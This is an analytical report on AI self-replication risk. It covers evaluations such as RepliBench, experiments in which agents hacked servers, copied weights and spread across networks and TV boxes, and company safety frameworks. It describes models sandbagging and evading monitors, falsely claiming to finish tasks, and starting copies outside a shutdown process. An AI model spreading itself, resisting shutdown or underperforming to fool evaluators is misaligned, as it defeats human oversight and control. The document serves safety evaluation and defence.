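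Less than a year later, a newer model could do most of the tasks. In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved Claude Opus 4.7's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude's help had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. Opus 4.7 still could not control the robot well enough to nudge the ball back, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that could. The experiment covered only one robot and three trials, but Anthropic had made no special effort to train the model for robotics.

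The gap between writing code for a robot and controlling its movements appears in other tests too. When Berman and colleagues had models direct a simulated robot arm movement by movement, the models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a fallen humanoid robot to stand. The models were also too slow to keep a legged robot balanced, which requires about 83 corrections a second. They could produce less than one a second, so the researchers paused the simulation while waiting for each answer.

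Language models did much better when they could instruct a separate neural network trained to control the robot. On familiar tasks, that network did even better without the language model's instructions. The strongest models helped only on tasks the network could not do by itself. Even so, this arrangement gives the best idea of what a real system could do, because such software is available for many robots and an AI system would have no reason to control the joints directly.

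Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested 15 models on the five skills a small drone needs to find and follow a person in an office, and compared them with programs that people had written with help from AI agents. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat those programs on four skills, but on average only three. It could not build an accurate map of the office, and in the full test it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect models to succeed at the full task suddenly once they can make the map, because the other parts already work.

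### Factories that build factories

AI systems would need many capable robots to replace human labour. Epoch AI finds that production of robots of all kinds doubles about every three years on average. The supply of one component, a precision gear that slows a motor and increases its force, limits humanoid robot production to around 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies manufacturers now make roughly 17,000 a year. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise, but does not expect growth to speed up much until new factories open.

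Growth could be far quicker if robots built and ran the factories. In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could build a copy of everything they contain about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, although Davidson and Hadshar thought this especially uncertain. AI Frontiers' "AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion" used American government tables of what industries buy from each other, and also found that fully automated production would double roughly once a year.

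Doubling every year is a demanding assumption. If all new output goes straight into expansion, robots and factories worth $100 billion would have to produce additional robots and factories at a rate of about $69 billion a year, after replacing whatever wears out. Today's economies grow far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what they produce and partly because new machines need workers.

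Davidson and Hadshar also expected growth to speed up as robots improved, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots does, a thousandfold increase takes about two years. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings in numbers, it takes seven and a half years, and with no speed-up it takes ten. Any of these rates would transform an economy, but all are far slower than copying software, because a robot population would have to mine, refine, manufacture and assemble everything itself.

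The main disagreement is over how soon the robot stage could begin. AI Frontiers argues that AI able to do all mental work could also design the machinery for physical work fairly easily. Project Fetch gives this some support, because general improvements in AI let a model do in ten minutes what had taken a team a day. Sceptics can answer that control software is only part of the difficulty. Reliable hands, spare parts and safe operation in messy places all require long physical testing, and many of the tests cannot run faster than real time.

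Even in the fast scenario, a hidden AI system would have little chance to build its own industry. Robot factories need land, power and raw materials, and people would have to build the first ones. Companies would more likely build this industry openly because it was profitable, and an AI system could then gain control of the robots. Until robots can maintain the power stations and chip plants, any such system would need human workers.

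## Tests of the separate skills that replication needs

To spread onto machines nobody gave it access to, an AI system would need several different skills, from obtaining hardware to keeping a copy running. Researchers have tested these skills separately since 2023 and have only more recently run the whole sequence in one experiment.

### Why evaluators split replication into parts

If evaluators test only the whole sequence, a model that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. In OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o, for example, one task was to set up an open-weight model on a cloud account that the testers had provided. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps. Even if every trial had a 3 per cent chance of success, 100 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The result therefore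 showed that GPT-4o was unreliable at the task, but gave little indication of how soon a later model might succeed.

The whole sequence is also hard to test realistically. An agent would have to earn real money, deal with real companies and survive real attempts to shut it down, and few evaluators could justify letting it try. Tests of single skills can use simulated payment companies and cloud providers inside a sealed environment.

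*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, is the most systematic attempt to test these skills separately. Engineers use "fault trees" to work out which combinations of broken parts could cause an accident. The institute adapted this method to work backwards from successful replication to four necessary abilities: obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running outside human control. It then divided each ability into pieces small enough to test.

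The institute argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate. A developer could therefore use failure on a task as evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Passing every task doesn't show that a model can replicate, because it might do each one separately and still fail to put them together. The institute's argument also assumes that replication requires all of the listed abilities, but an agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights, and a human helper could supply a skill that the agent lacks.

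### What scores on the parts imply about the whole

Suppose that replication takes ten steps and an agent completes each one 90 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the others, the agent completes all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

| Success at each step | All of 4 steps | All of 10 steps | All of 20 steps |
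|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

Modest improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. If a task has ten steps, increasing the success rate at each step from 80 to 95 per cent raises the overall success rate from 11 to 60 per cent.

In practice, the steps are not independent. Some machines and networks are easier to work with than others, so an agent that finds one step easy in a given setting will probably find the next one easy too. Suppose the agent succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time in half of all settings and 81 per cent of the time in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 90 per cent, but it completes the whole sequence 51 per cent of the time.

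Dependence between steps can also lower the overall success rate. Evaluators usually start each test from a tidy state they have prepared, while an agent attempting the full sequence starts each step from whatever it left behind. A careless shortcut might count as a success at step three and make step seven impossible. Ten scores of 90 per cent, on their own, are compatible with any overall rate between zero and 90 per cent. The overall rate is zero if every run fails exactly one step, and 90 per cent if the same 10 per cent of runs fail every step.

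If the agent in the example can make two independent attempts at each step, it gets through a step 99 per cent of the time, and its overall success rate rises from 35 to 90 per cent. But it has to notice that the first attempt failed, which is one reason Kinniment and colleagues included that skill in their definition of ARA. It also may not get a second attempt if a company has closed its account or an administrator has become suspicious. And if the model lacks a skill, more attempts make little difference, because they will tend to fail in the same way.

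### The tests of 2023 and 2024

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on their twelve tasks, which ranged from simple searches to setting up a language model on a server. The agents failed all but the easiest tasks, which was reassuring about the models of 2023 but much less so about their successors. Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests could rule out ARA in the next generation of models, and they expected that further training of the existing ones could produce considerably more competent agents.

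In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models on "self-proliferation", as well as persuasion, cybersecurity and the ability to reason about themselves. They tried to measure how close a model came to succeeding when it failed a self-proliferation task. To do this, they divided the tasks into milestones and estimated how much expert help an agent needed to complete them. An expert could, for example, choose the best of several actions that the model proposed.

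Phuong and colleagues measured this help in bits. Choosing one of eight proposals supplies three bits, since three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight. Two models that both fail without help can therefore get different scores, and the one that needs fewer bits is closer to working alone. The researchers found no strong dangerous abilities in the Gemini models but reported early warning signs.

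### RepliBench

In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

The ten attempts make these scores look more impressive than they are. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a probability of

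1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

of succeeding at least once in ten. This reaches 50 per cent when p is only 6.7 per cent, so a model can pass the mark on a task that it fails more than nine times out of ten.

Whether the measure is too generous depends on how many attempts a real agent would get. If each of ten steps had a 6.7 per cent success rate per attempt, an agent with ten independent attempts at each step would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of completing the sequence. With fifty attempts at each, its chance would be 73 per cent. The ability to recognise a failure and keep retrying could therefore matter as much as skill.

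The models did best at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting suitable servers from a cloud provider. They could extract weights from weakly protected systems and write programs that spread by themselves, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity checks that banks and similar companies require. They also struggled to get past more realistic defences around the weights and to set up agents that would keep running reliably.

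These failures matter more than the number of passes. If every step in a sequence is necessary, an agent that can't do one of them can't complete the sequence, however good it is at the others. Black and colleagues concluded that the five models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but added that the ability could emerge soon if models improved in the weak areas or had human help with them.

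Some failures had little to do with skill. According to the AI Security Institute, models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or ignored parts of it that seemed ethically dubious. Some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. The scores therefore reflect willingness as well as ability, and an open-weight model might score higher if someone trained it not to refuse.

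A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of this and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This is good evidence against sandbagging only if models reveal such plans in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a leading model released in September 2026, could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score from such a model harder to trust.

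### How the scores have changed

The AI Security Institute later tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The institute still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in the real world, where they would have to complete several harder versions of these tasks in a row, unnoticed. Models remained better at obtaining compute and money than at installing copies and keeping them running.

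An average of 60 per cent does not show whether a model could complete a sequence that required passing all 11 evaluations. A model that always passed seven and never passed the other four would average 64 per cent but could not complete the sequence, while a model that scored 60 per cent on every evaluation could complete it, given enough attempts. The uneven results across the four abilities suggest that the real models were somewhere between these two cases.

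These scores cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better. If METR's time horizon has kept doubling every 131 days, it grew about ninefold between October 2025 and December 2026.

Short tests measure the ability to keep copies running worst of all. Suppose that breakdowns and defenders together stop 1 per cent of running copies each day, so that a copy lasts 100 days on average. If a copy needs 19 days to earn enough to pay for a successor, it could pay for about five. If the daily loss were 10 per cent, the average copy would last ten days and the population would shrink. An evaluator who ran ten copies for one day each would see all ten survive 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 35 per cent of the time in the second, so ten survivals would do little to show whether the population would grow or shrink.

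### Copying on a prepared machine

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that two AI models had replicated themselves. They connected open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba to a program that let the models operate a computer, and instructed them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's did so in 90 per cent, but these rates are rough because each model had only ten trials. Four months later, the institute concluded that leading models, which were stronger than these two, could not yet replicate.

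The team extended the work in March 2025 with *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*. This time 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including one whose model had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. Models with greater general ability tended to do better.

The two teams reached opposite conclusions mainly because they tested different things. The Fudan researchers had already put the weights on a suitable machine and given the agent permission to use it. The agent only had to copy some files and start a program, which system administrators do routinely and a short script can do without any AI. It did not have to get past any security, pay any bills or hide from anyone. The copy also ran on the same machine, so the experiment does not meet the strict definition of self-replication.

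It was realistic for the Fudan team to give an agent the weights of an open-weight model, and the agents still had to plan the work and deal with unexpected problems without human help. The experiments are good evidence that even small models can carry out this step, and that defenders shouldn't rely on it being difficult, but they provide almost no evidence about the other steps. A person with the machine and the weights could start the copies themselves, so an agent that does it for them adds little danger.

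*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of five command-line tasks, avoids some of this confusion by giving separate grades for producing a working copy and for whether replication persists and works in different computing environments. The models struggled most with retaining earlier context and making decisions in groups of several agents. This fits the institute's finding that models are weakest in the later stages.

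### What companies do with the results

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all once listed replication in their safety frameworks as an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. None of the three now treats replication alone as enough to require them.

| Company | Original treatment of replication | Current treatment | Closest current thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trigger for stricter safeguards | No threshold | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
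| Google | An "autonomy" level | No threshold | Stealth and situational awareness; AI research |
| OpenAI | Part of a tracked risk, "model autonomy" | Research category | Cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |

Anthropic set its original threshold partly to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By October 2024 the company had decided that replication ability at that level did not require the stricter safeguards, so it downgraded the threshold to a checkpoint.

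The closest threshold in the July 2026 version concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic worries that such a system could sabotage the training or safety testing of its successors, which it could do without copying itself.

Google's first framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no such level. It has one for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. When a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the risk, including from use inside the company. For models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research, the framework also recommends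 stronger security around the weights, which would make it harder for a model to steal its own weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to its research category because it thought its understanding of the threat was not mature enough. The framework lists making ARA a tracked risk as the response.

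OpenAI also defines ARA much more narrowly than Kinniment and colleagues did. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must also do this without relying on abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories, so a model that spreads by breaking into computers would come under cybersecurity.

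The cybersecurity category already leads to some of the safeguards that a replication threshold might require. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the highest cybersecurity level, "Critical". In response, OpenAI isolated it more strictly, encrypted its saved weights and monitored its full activity, including its written reasoning. These measures also make it harder for Astra to copy its own weights, regardless of how it would score on RepliBench.

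OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers replication indirectly. It sets out three levels for loss of control and gives, as an example of the highest, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Like the AI Security Institute, OpenAI accepts that a test may help to rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but that a model that passes has not necessarily reached it.

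The best argument for dropping replication as a separate threshold is that a model good enough to spread and survive would probably cross a threshold for hacking or AI research first. The argument for keeping it is that a company may not be able to describe in advance how a persistent population of agents would cause severe harm, and by the time it can, it may be too late to remove them. OpenAI's own criteria give weight to irreversible harms, and the AI Security Institute warns that replication may be especially hard to reverse.

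Another weakness is that each company's framework covers only its own models, while replication is simplest with open-weight models. Tests of hosted models can still give early warning. The institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the leading hosted ones, so a replication skill that appears in a hosted model may be freely available within a year.

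## Laboratory demonstrations of complete self-replication

The AI Security Institute acknowledged that a model could pass every test in RepliBench, which measures skills separately, and still fail to replicate itself from start to finish. Between May and October 2026, three research teams had AI agents attempt all or most of the replication sequence in a single run. All three teams made breaking into computers easier than it would normally be, and some also simplified other steps. These simplifications are a large part of why the results alarmed some experts and seemed unremarkable to others.

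### Copying from one server to the next

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into another computer and leave a working copy of itself there. They ran an agent on one server and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. They told the agent where to find the second server and instructed it to take over that server and copy itself there. The agent then worked without human help. They counted a run as a success if the model on the second server answered queries.

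The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights, while the hosted Claude and GPT models installed the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model | What it installed | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
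| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |

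Some models often refused the task, and whether to count those runs depends on who might use the model. A criminal could train an open-weight model not to refuse, so the higher rates, which exclude refusals, are the better guide to deliberate misuse. The rates for all runs show how the models behaved as their developers released them. Refusals were also erratic, with the largest Qwen model refusing 62 per cent of the time against the first target, never against a second, and 78 per cent of the time in tests at the third stage.

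With so few runs, small differences between models mean little. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, matched GPT-5.4 at 33 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen and 20 to 50 per cent for GPT-5.4. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much too large to be due to chance.

That rise came almost entirely from models getting better, over those nine months, at moving a large model to an unfamiliar server and getting it running, rather than from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced a working copy in 29. The Fudan researchers had found that even small models could copy themselves on a machine prepared for the purpose, but most models failed at this step on an unprepared server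 until 2026.

The targets were too easy to show much about hacking. Each application had one simple weakness, lacked the defences companies normally add, and made login details easier to reach than real applications usually do. Air and colleagues list these among the study's limitations and describe the copying as their main contribution. They attribute most of the failures in the copying stage to transfers that took too long or agents that ran out of room for text, rather than to a lack of ability. Those failures still count, because an agent outside the laboratory would run into the same problems.

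### Copies that make further copies

To spread, a copy must be able to make another copy. Air and colleagues tested this by starting the largest Qwen model from a server that an earlier run had set up and giving it a new target with a different kind of weakness. The model succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second stage and 6 per cent at the third. Combined with the 19 per cent success rate at the first stage, this implies that a single attempt at all three would succeed about once in a thousand times. The researchers reached the later stages by repeating each earlier stage until a run succeeded.

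Qwen3.6-27B later completed a chain without such help. Air and colleagues rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to an agent on the first. The agent took over the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

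This was the clearest demonstration of self-replication up to that point, because every copy contained the full model and no person intervened between stages. But it was a single chain, so it doesn't provide a reliable success rate. If each stage had the 33 per cent success rate from the earlier tests, a chain of three would succeed about one time in 27. The researchers also chose in advance which machine each copy would find next. Each copy made only one successor, but a population grows only if the average copy makes more than one before someone removes it.

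Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, and conclude that copies could multiply faster than people could respond. However, the ten-day figure covers ordinary intrusions, most of which don't run a large model on some of the victim's most expensive chips, so companies might detect a copy sooner.

Two outside specialists made a similar point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that the agents had carried out fairly standard intrusion tasks, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware to feasibly copy itself. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Both were more worried about criminals using such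 agents than about agents acting on their own.

Specialists who spoke to Live Science also expected the copying to be easy to notice, since an agent would have to move hundreds of gigabytes across a network that the company monitors. The largest Qwen model's files total about 119 gigabytes. The objection is weaker for smaller models, and Air and colleagues note that companies that run AI models routinely move files this large. Those companies are also the most likely to have suitable chips.

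### A week on a network of 33 machines

In June, Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and two other institutions, published a test of how far an AI worm could spread through a varied network when nobody told it which machine to attack next. They built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and planted weaknesses that are common in real companies. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time.

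On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The number of machines with copies typically varied by about three from run to run. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

Guan and colleagues state that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network and copied itself to 61.8 per cent. The second figure is correct (20.4 of 33 machines), but the worm took over 23.1 machines, which is only 70.0 per cent of 33. The paper's 73.8 per cent comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of weaknesses the worm found. The mistake is small and does not affect the study's conclusion.

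The worm left a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it took over, a much higher rate than most models achieved in the Palisade tests. However, it installed the whole model only on machines with a suitable chip. Many of its copies were just the agent program, which sent its queries to a model elsewhere in the network. The 20.4 copies therefore include some that would not meet the strict definition of self-replication. A defender could disable these partial copies without removing them, by cleaning every machine that was running a model.

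An ordinary worm carries a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so fixing those weaknesses stops it. This worm worked out a separate approach for each machine. The most important result for defenders is that it used published security warnings to exploit three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. Warnings meant to help administrators could therefore help such a worm too, and companies often take months to install a fix.

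Small models had done badly in earlier tests of hacking and replication. Guan and colleagues think that the main cause was missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning, and that a well-designed agent program can supply much of that knowledge. If they are right, tests that pair a small model with a basic agent program underestimate what the model can do.

Their percentages are still a poor guide to how far the worm would spread in a real company, because the researchers had put weaknesses throughout the network. If only a tenth of the machines had a weakness, and the worm succeeded on those at the same rate as in the experiment, it would reach about two machines out of 33. It might reach fewer if it had to get through well-protected machines first.

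Guan and colleagues also made the worm less capable than a criminal's version might be, by not designing it to hide and by building in features to contain it. They left important details out of the paper and restricted access to the code. That was sensible, but other researchers can't check the results until the university sets up a process for vetting those who want access.

### TV boxes and other cheap hardware

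Both experiments depended on machines with expensive chips, which limits how far such a system could spread. In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether AI systems could spread across cheap household devices instead (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). They ran several separate tests and concluded that small models might be only months away from being able to do this.

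In one test, the researchers checked whether a useful model could run on such devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, so they divided it among all 15, and it ran at 0.39 tokens a second. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the researchers divided the model themselves, so this test doesn't show whether a model could have done it.

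At 0.39 tokens a second, the 15 boxes would write about 34,000 tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated that a model needs between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which would take the boxes between three days and a month. This helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such hardware to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days.

A very large number of devices would not add up to much computing power either. 华尔街见闻 describes the researchers' calculation for Kimwolf, a botnet that peaked at more than two million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, or as much as 40 H100 chips, but the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group gives a total of about 52,000. Devices in different homes would probably be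 slower still, because the 15 boxes in the test shared a local network.

Anyone can rent 40 H100s for about $110 an hour, so a botnet of two million devices would be a very poor way to gain computing power and would not threaten the leading developers' position. The concern is that it would be hard to remove, because nobody can switch off TV boxes in two million homes the way a data centre's owner can switch off 40 chips in minutes.

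Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a model could cope with unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion weights got inference running on eight of the nine types of device they tried. According to 华尔街见闻, the model was Qwen3.5-9B, and it installed a different model, Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights. The result is impressive for a model of this size, since getting a language model to run on an unusual device often takes a skilled person hours. It also suggests an advantage over ordinary worms, whose authors have to prepare them for each kind of device.

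Copies could also learn from earlier copies. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, without further training. This suggests that testing one fresh copy could underestimate what a population of copies can do if it keeps records.

### GLM-5.2 and the eight machines

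The test that attracted the most attention also came closest to demonstrating the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, placed a worm on one, and had it try to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step.

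Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 38 and 96 per cent. Reaching 39 of a possible 40 machines suggests that GLM-5.2 was reliable at the individual steps under these conditions, although machines in the same trial are not independent tests.

A more important limit is that GLM-5.2 was not copying itself. It was far too large for the devices, and it ran on a separate server while installing a model with eight billion weights on them. If someone had switched off that server, the small models would have kept running but probably could not have kept spreading. GLM-5.2 could manage the whole sequence of steps, but the models in the study that might fit on the devices could manage only parts of it and made mistakes when they had to string the steps together.

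Zhou and Freeman expect that if small models (up to 30 billion weights) keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability in this test by the end of 2026. They write that small models that spread by copying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

The forecast seems at odds with the Palisade results, in which a model with 27 billion weights had already copied itself through a chain of machines by May. The hardware probably explains most of the difference. Palisade's targets were servers with powerful chips, of the kind routinely used to run such models, while Anthropic's machines imitated devices that weren't designed to run them.

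Past progress is a reasonable guide to when small models will match GLM-5.2, but the forecast is about a simplified test. A model that just matched GLM-5.2 on that test would still need an unguarded way into each device, and it would have to do its planning on the devices themselves. At 0.39 tokens a second, a sequence that takes GLM-5.2 an hour on a fast server could take weeks, giving owners much more time to unplug a device.

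A single box has room only for a much weaker model. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an informal test of a one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one of the TV boxes. The model was asked to control three household devices. It followed its three rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one evening's experiment with one model, and models of this size will improve, but the smallest ones are clearly still very limited.

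### Objections to the Anthropic tests

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and heads the software company CIQ, dismissed the warning within a day of its publication. In posts that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread, left the target machines open without a password, and used their own testing software to launch the programs. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still had not shown what the headline claimed.

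Some of these objections are stronger than others. Telling an agent to spread is a fair way to measure capability, and a criminal would give the same instruction. The instruction would be a serious flaw only if the researchers had presented the result as evidence of what models do without being asked.

The missing password is a better objection, because breaking into machines is a large part of what a worm does. Zhou and Freeman accept this and, according to Saxton, call their results an upper bound for this reason, saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions that they had removed some security steps. Criminals already break into millions of poorly protected devices to build botnets such as Kimwolf, so the missing step is possible. This test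 could not show whether a small model could do it as part of a longer sequence.

The complaint about who launched the programs is harder to judge. If the researchers' software started each new copy, the agents never completed the last step of replication. But 华尔街见闻 gives the impression that the AI started the models and the next generation by itself. The complaint and the news account could both be partly right if the testing software started only the first program in each trial.

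The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the critics' argument that the tests did not demonstrate self-replication because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. Under the strict definition, the critics are right that this was not self-replication, because GLM-5.2 installed a different model. But their argument does not refute the forecast that small models may soon be able to do more.

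*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), published by Engadget, takes the milder view that the threat is less novel than it seems. Networks of hijacked TV boxes existed before language models. But a program that can work out how to use a device its author never planned for would be new, and Anthropic's test on nine types of hardware is fairly good evidence that small models are acquiring that skill.

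### How the three experiments compare

| | Air and colleagues (May) | Guan and colleagues (June) | Zhou and Freeman (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a model break into a server and copy itself there? | How far can an AI worm spread through a varied network in a week? | Could AI systems spread across cheap devices? |
| Setting | Vulnerable servers with powerful chips | 33 virtual machines with planted weaknesses | Real TV boxes, nine types of hardware and eight emulated devices |
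| Main result | 33% success for the best open-weight model; one chain across four machines | Copies on 20.4 machines on average, in 15 runs | All eight devices reached in four of five trials |
| What the agent installed | Its own weights, or a Qwen model if the agent was Claude or GPT | The full model on machines with suitable chips, the agent program alone on others | A smaller model than the one in charge |
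| What the researchers made easier | Finding targets and breaking in | Breaking in, because weaknesses were common | Breaking in, and running the model in charge |

Palisade's tests of open-weight models are the best evidence that current models can replicate in the strict sense, while the Toronto worm is better evidence that agents can navigate a network on their own. The Anthropic tests raise the possibility of spreading to cheap devices, but they covered only separate pieces of that process. No single agent has shown all these abilities together, so combining the most impressive result from each study would describe a system that has not been demonstrated.

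The experiments could also underestimate the risk. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or adapt their agent programs to particular models, and the newest model they tested dates from spring 2026. A determined attacker could do both and use a newer model.

None of the three experiments tested whether an agent could find suitable targets across the open internet. Qwen3.6-27B needed about three attempts for each working copy when every target was vulnerable and had the right chip. If one reachable machine in a thousand met both conditions, an agent choosing machines at random would have to try about 3,000 for each copy. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, and they expect it to become easier as more companies install suitable chips.

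## Whether AI systems replicate or break out without being told to

The agents in all three experiments spread because researchers had told them to. Evidence about their propensity to spread without being told to comes from a few experiments and from a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their instructions on real computer systems.

### Copies started to keep a service running

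In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary server-management work, with instructions that never mentioned replication, and counted how many copies of themselves the agents started. The agents ran on a group of servers under Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, stops and counts copies of a service.

In the first task, user requests piled up and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. Three running copies were enough to do this. In the second, the agent had to keep its service available while an automatic process shut down copies to free resources. It could restart copies in the same place, where the process would remove them again, or set up a separate service that the process did not control. Each of 21 set-ups (18 models, some tested both with and without written reasoning) had ten trials per task. The replication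 chapter of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports identical figures for the first task, so the two publications describe the same experiment.

| Model | Load task: started copies | Load task: too many | Shutdown task: started copies | Shutdown task: separate service | Shutdown task: too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
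| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
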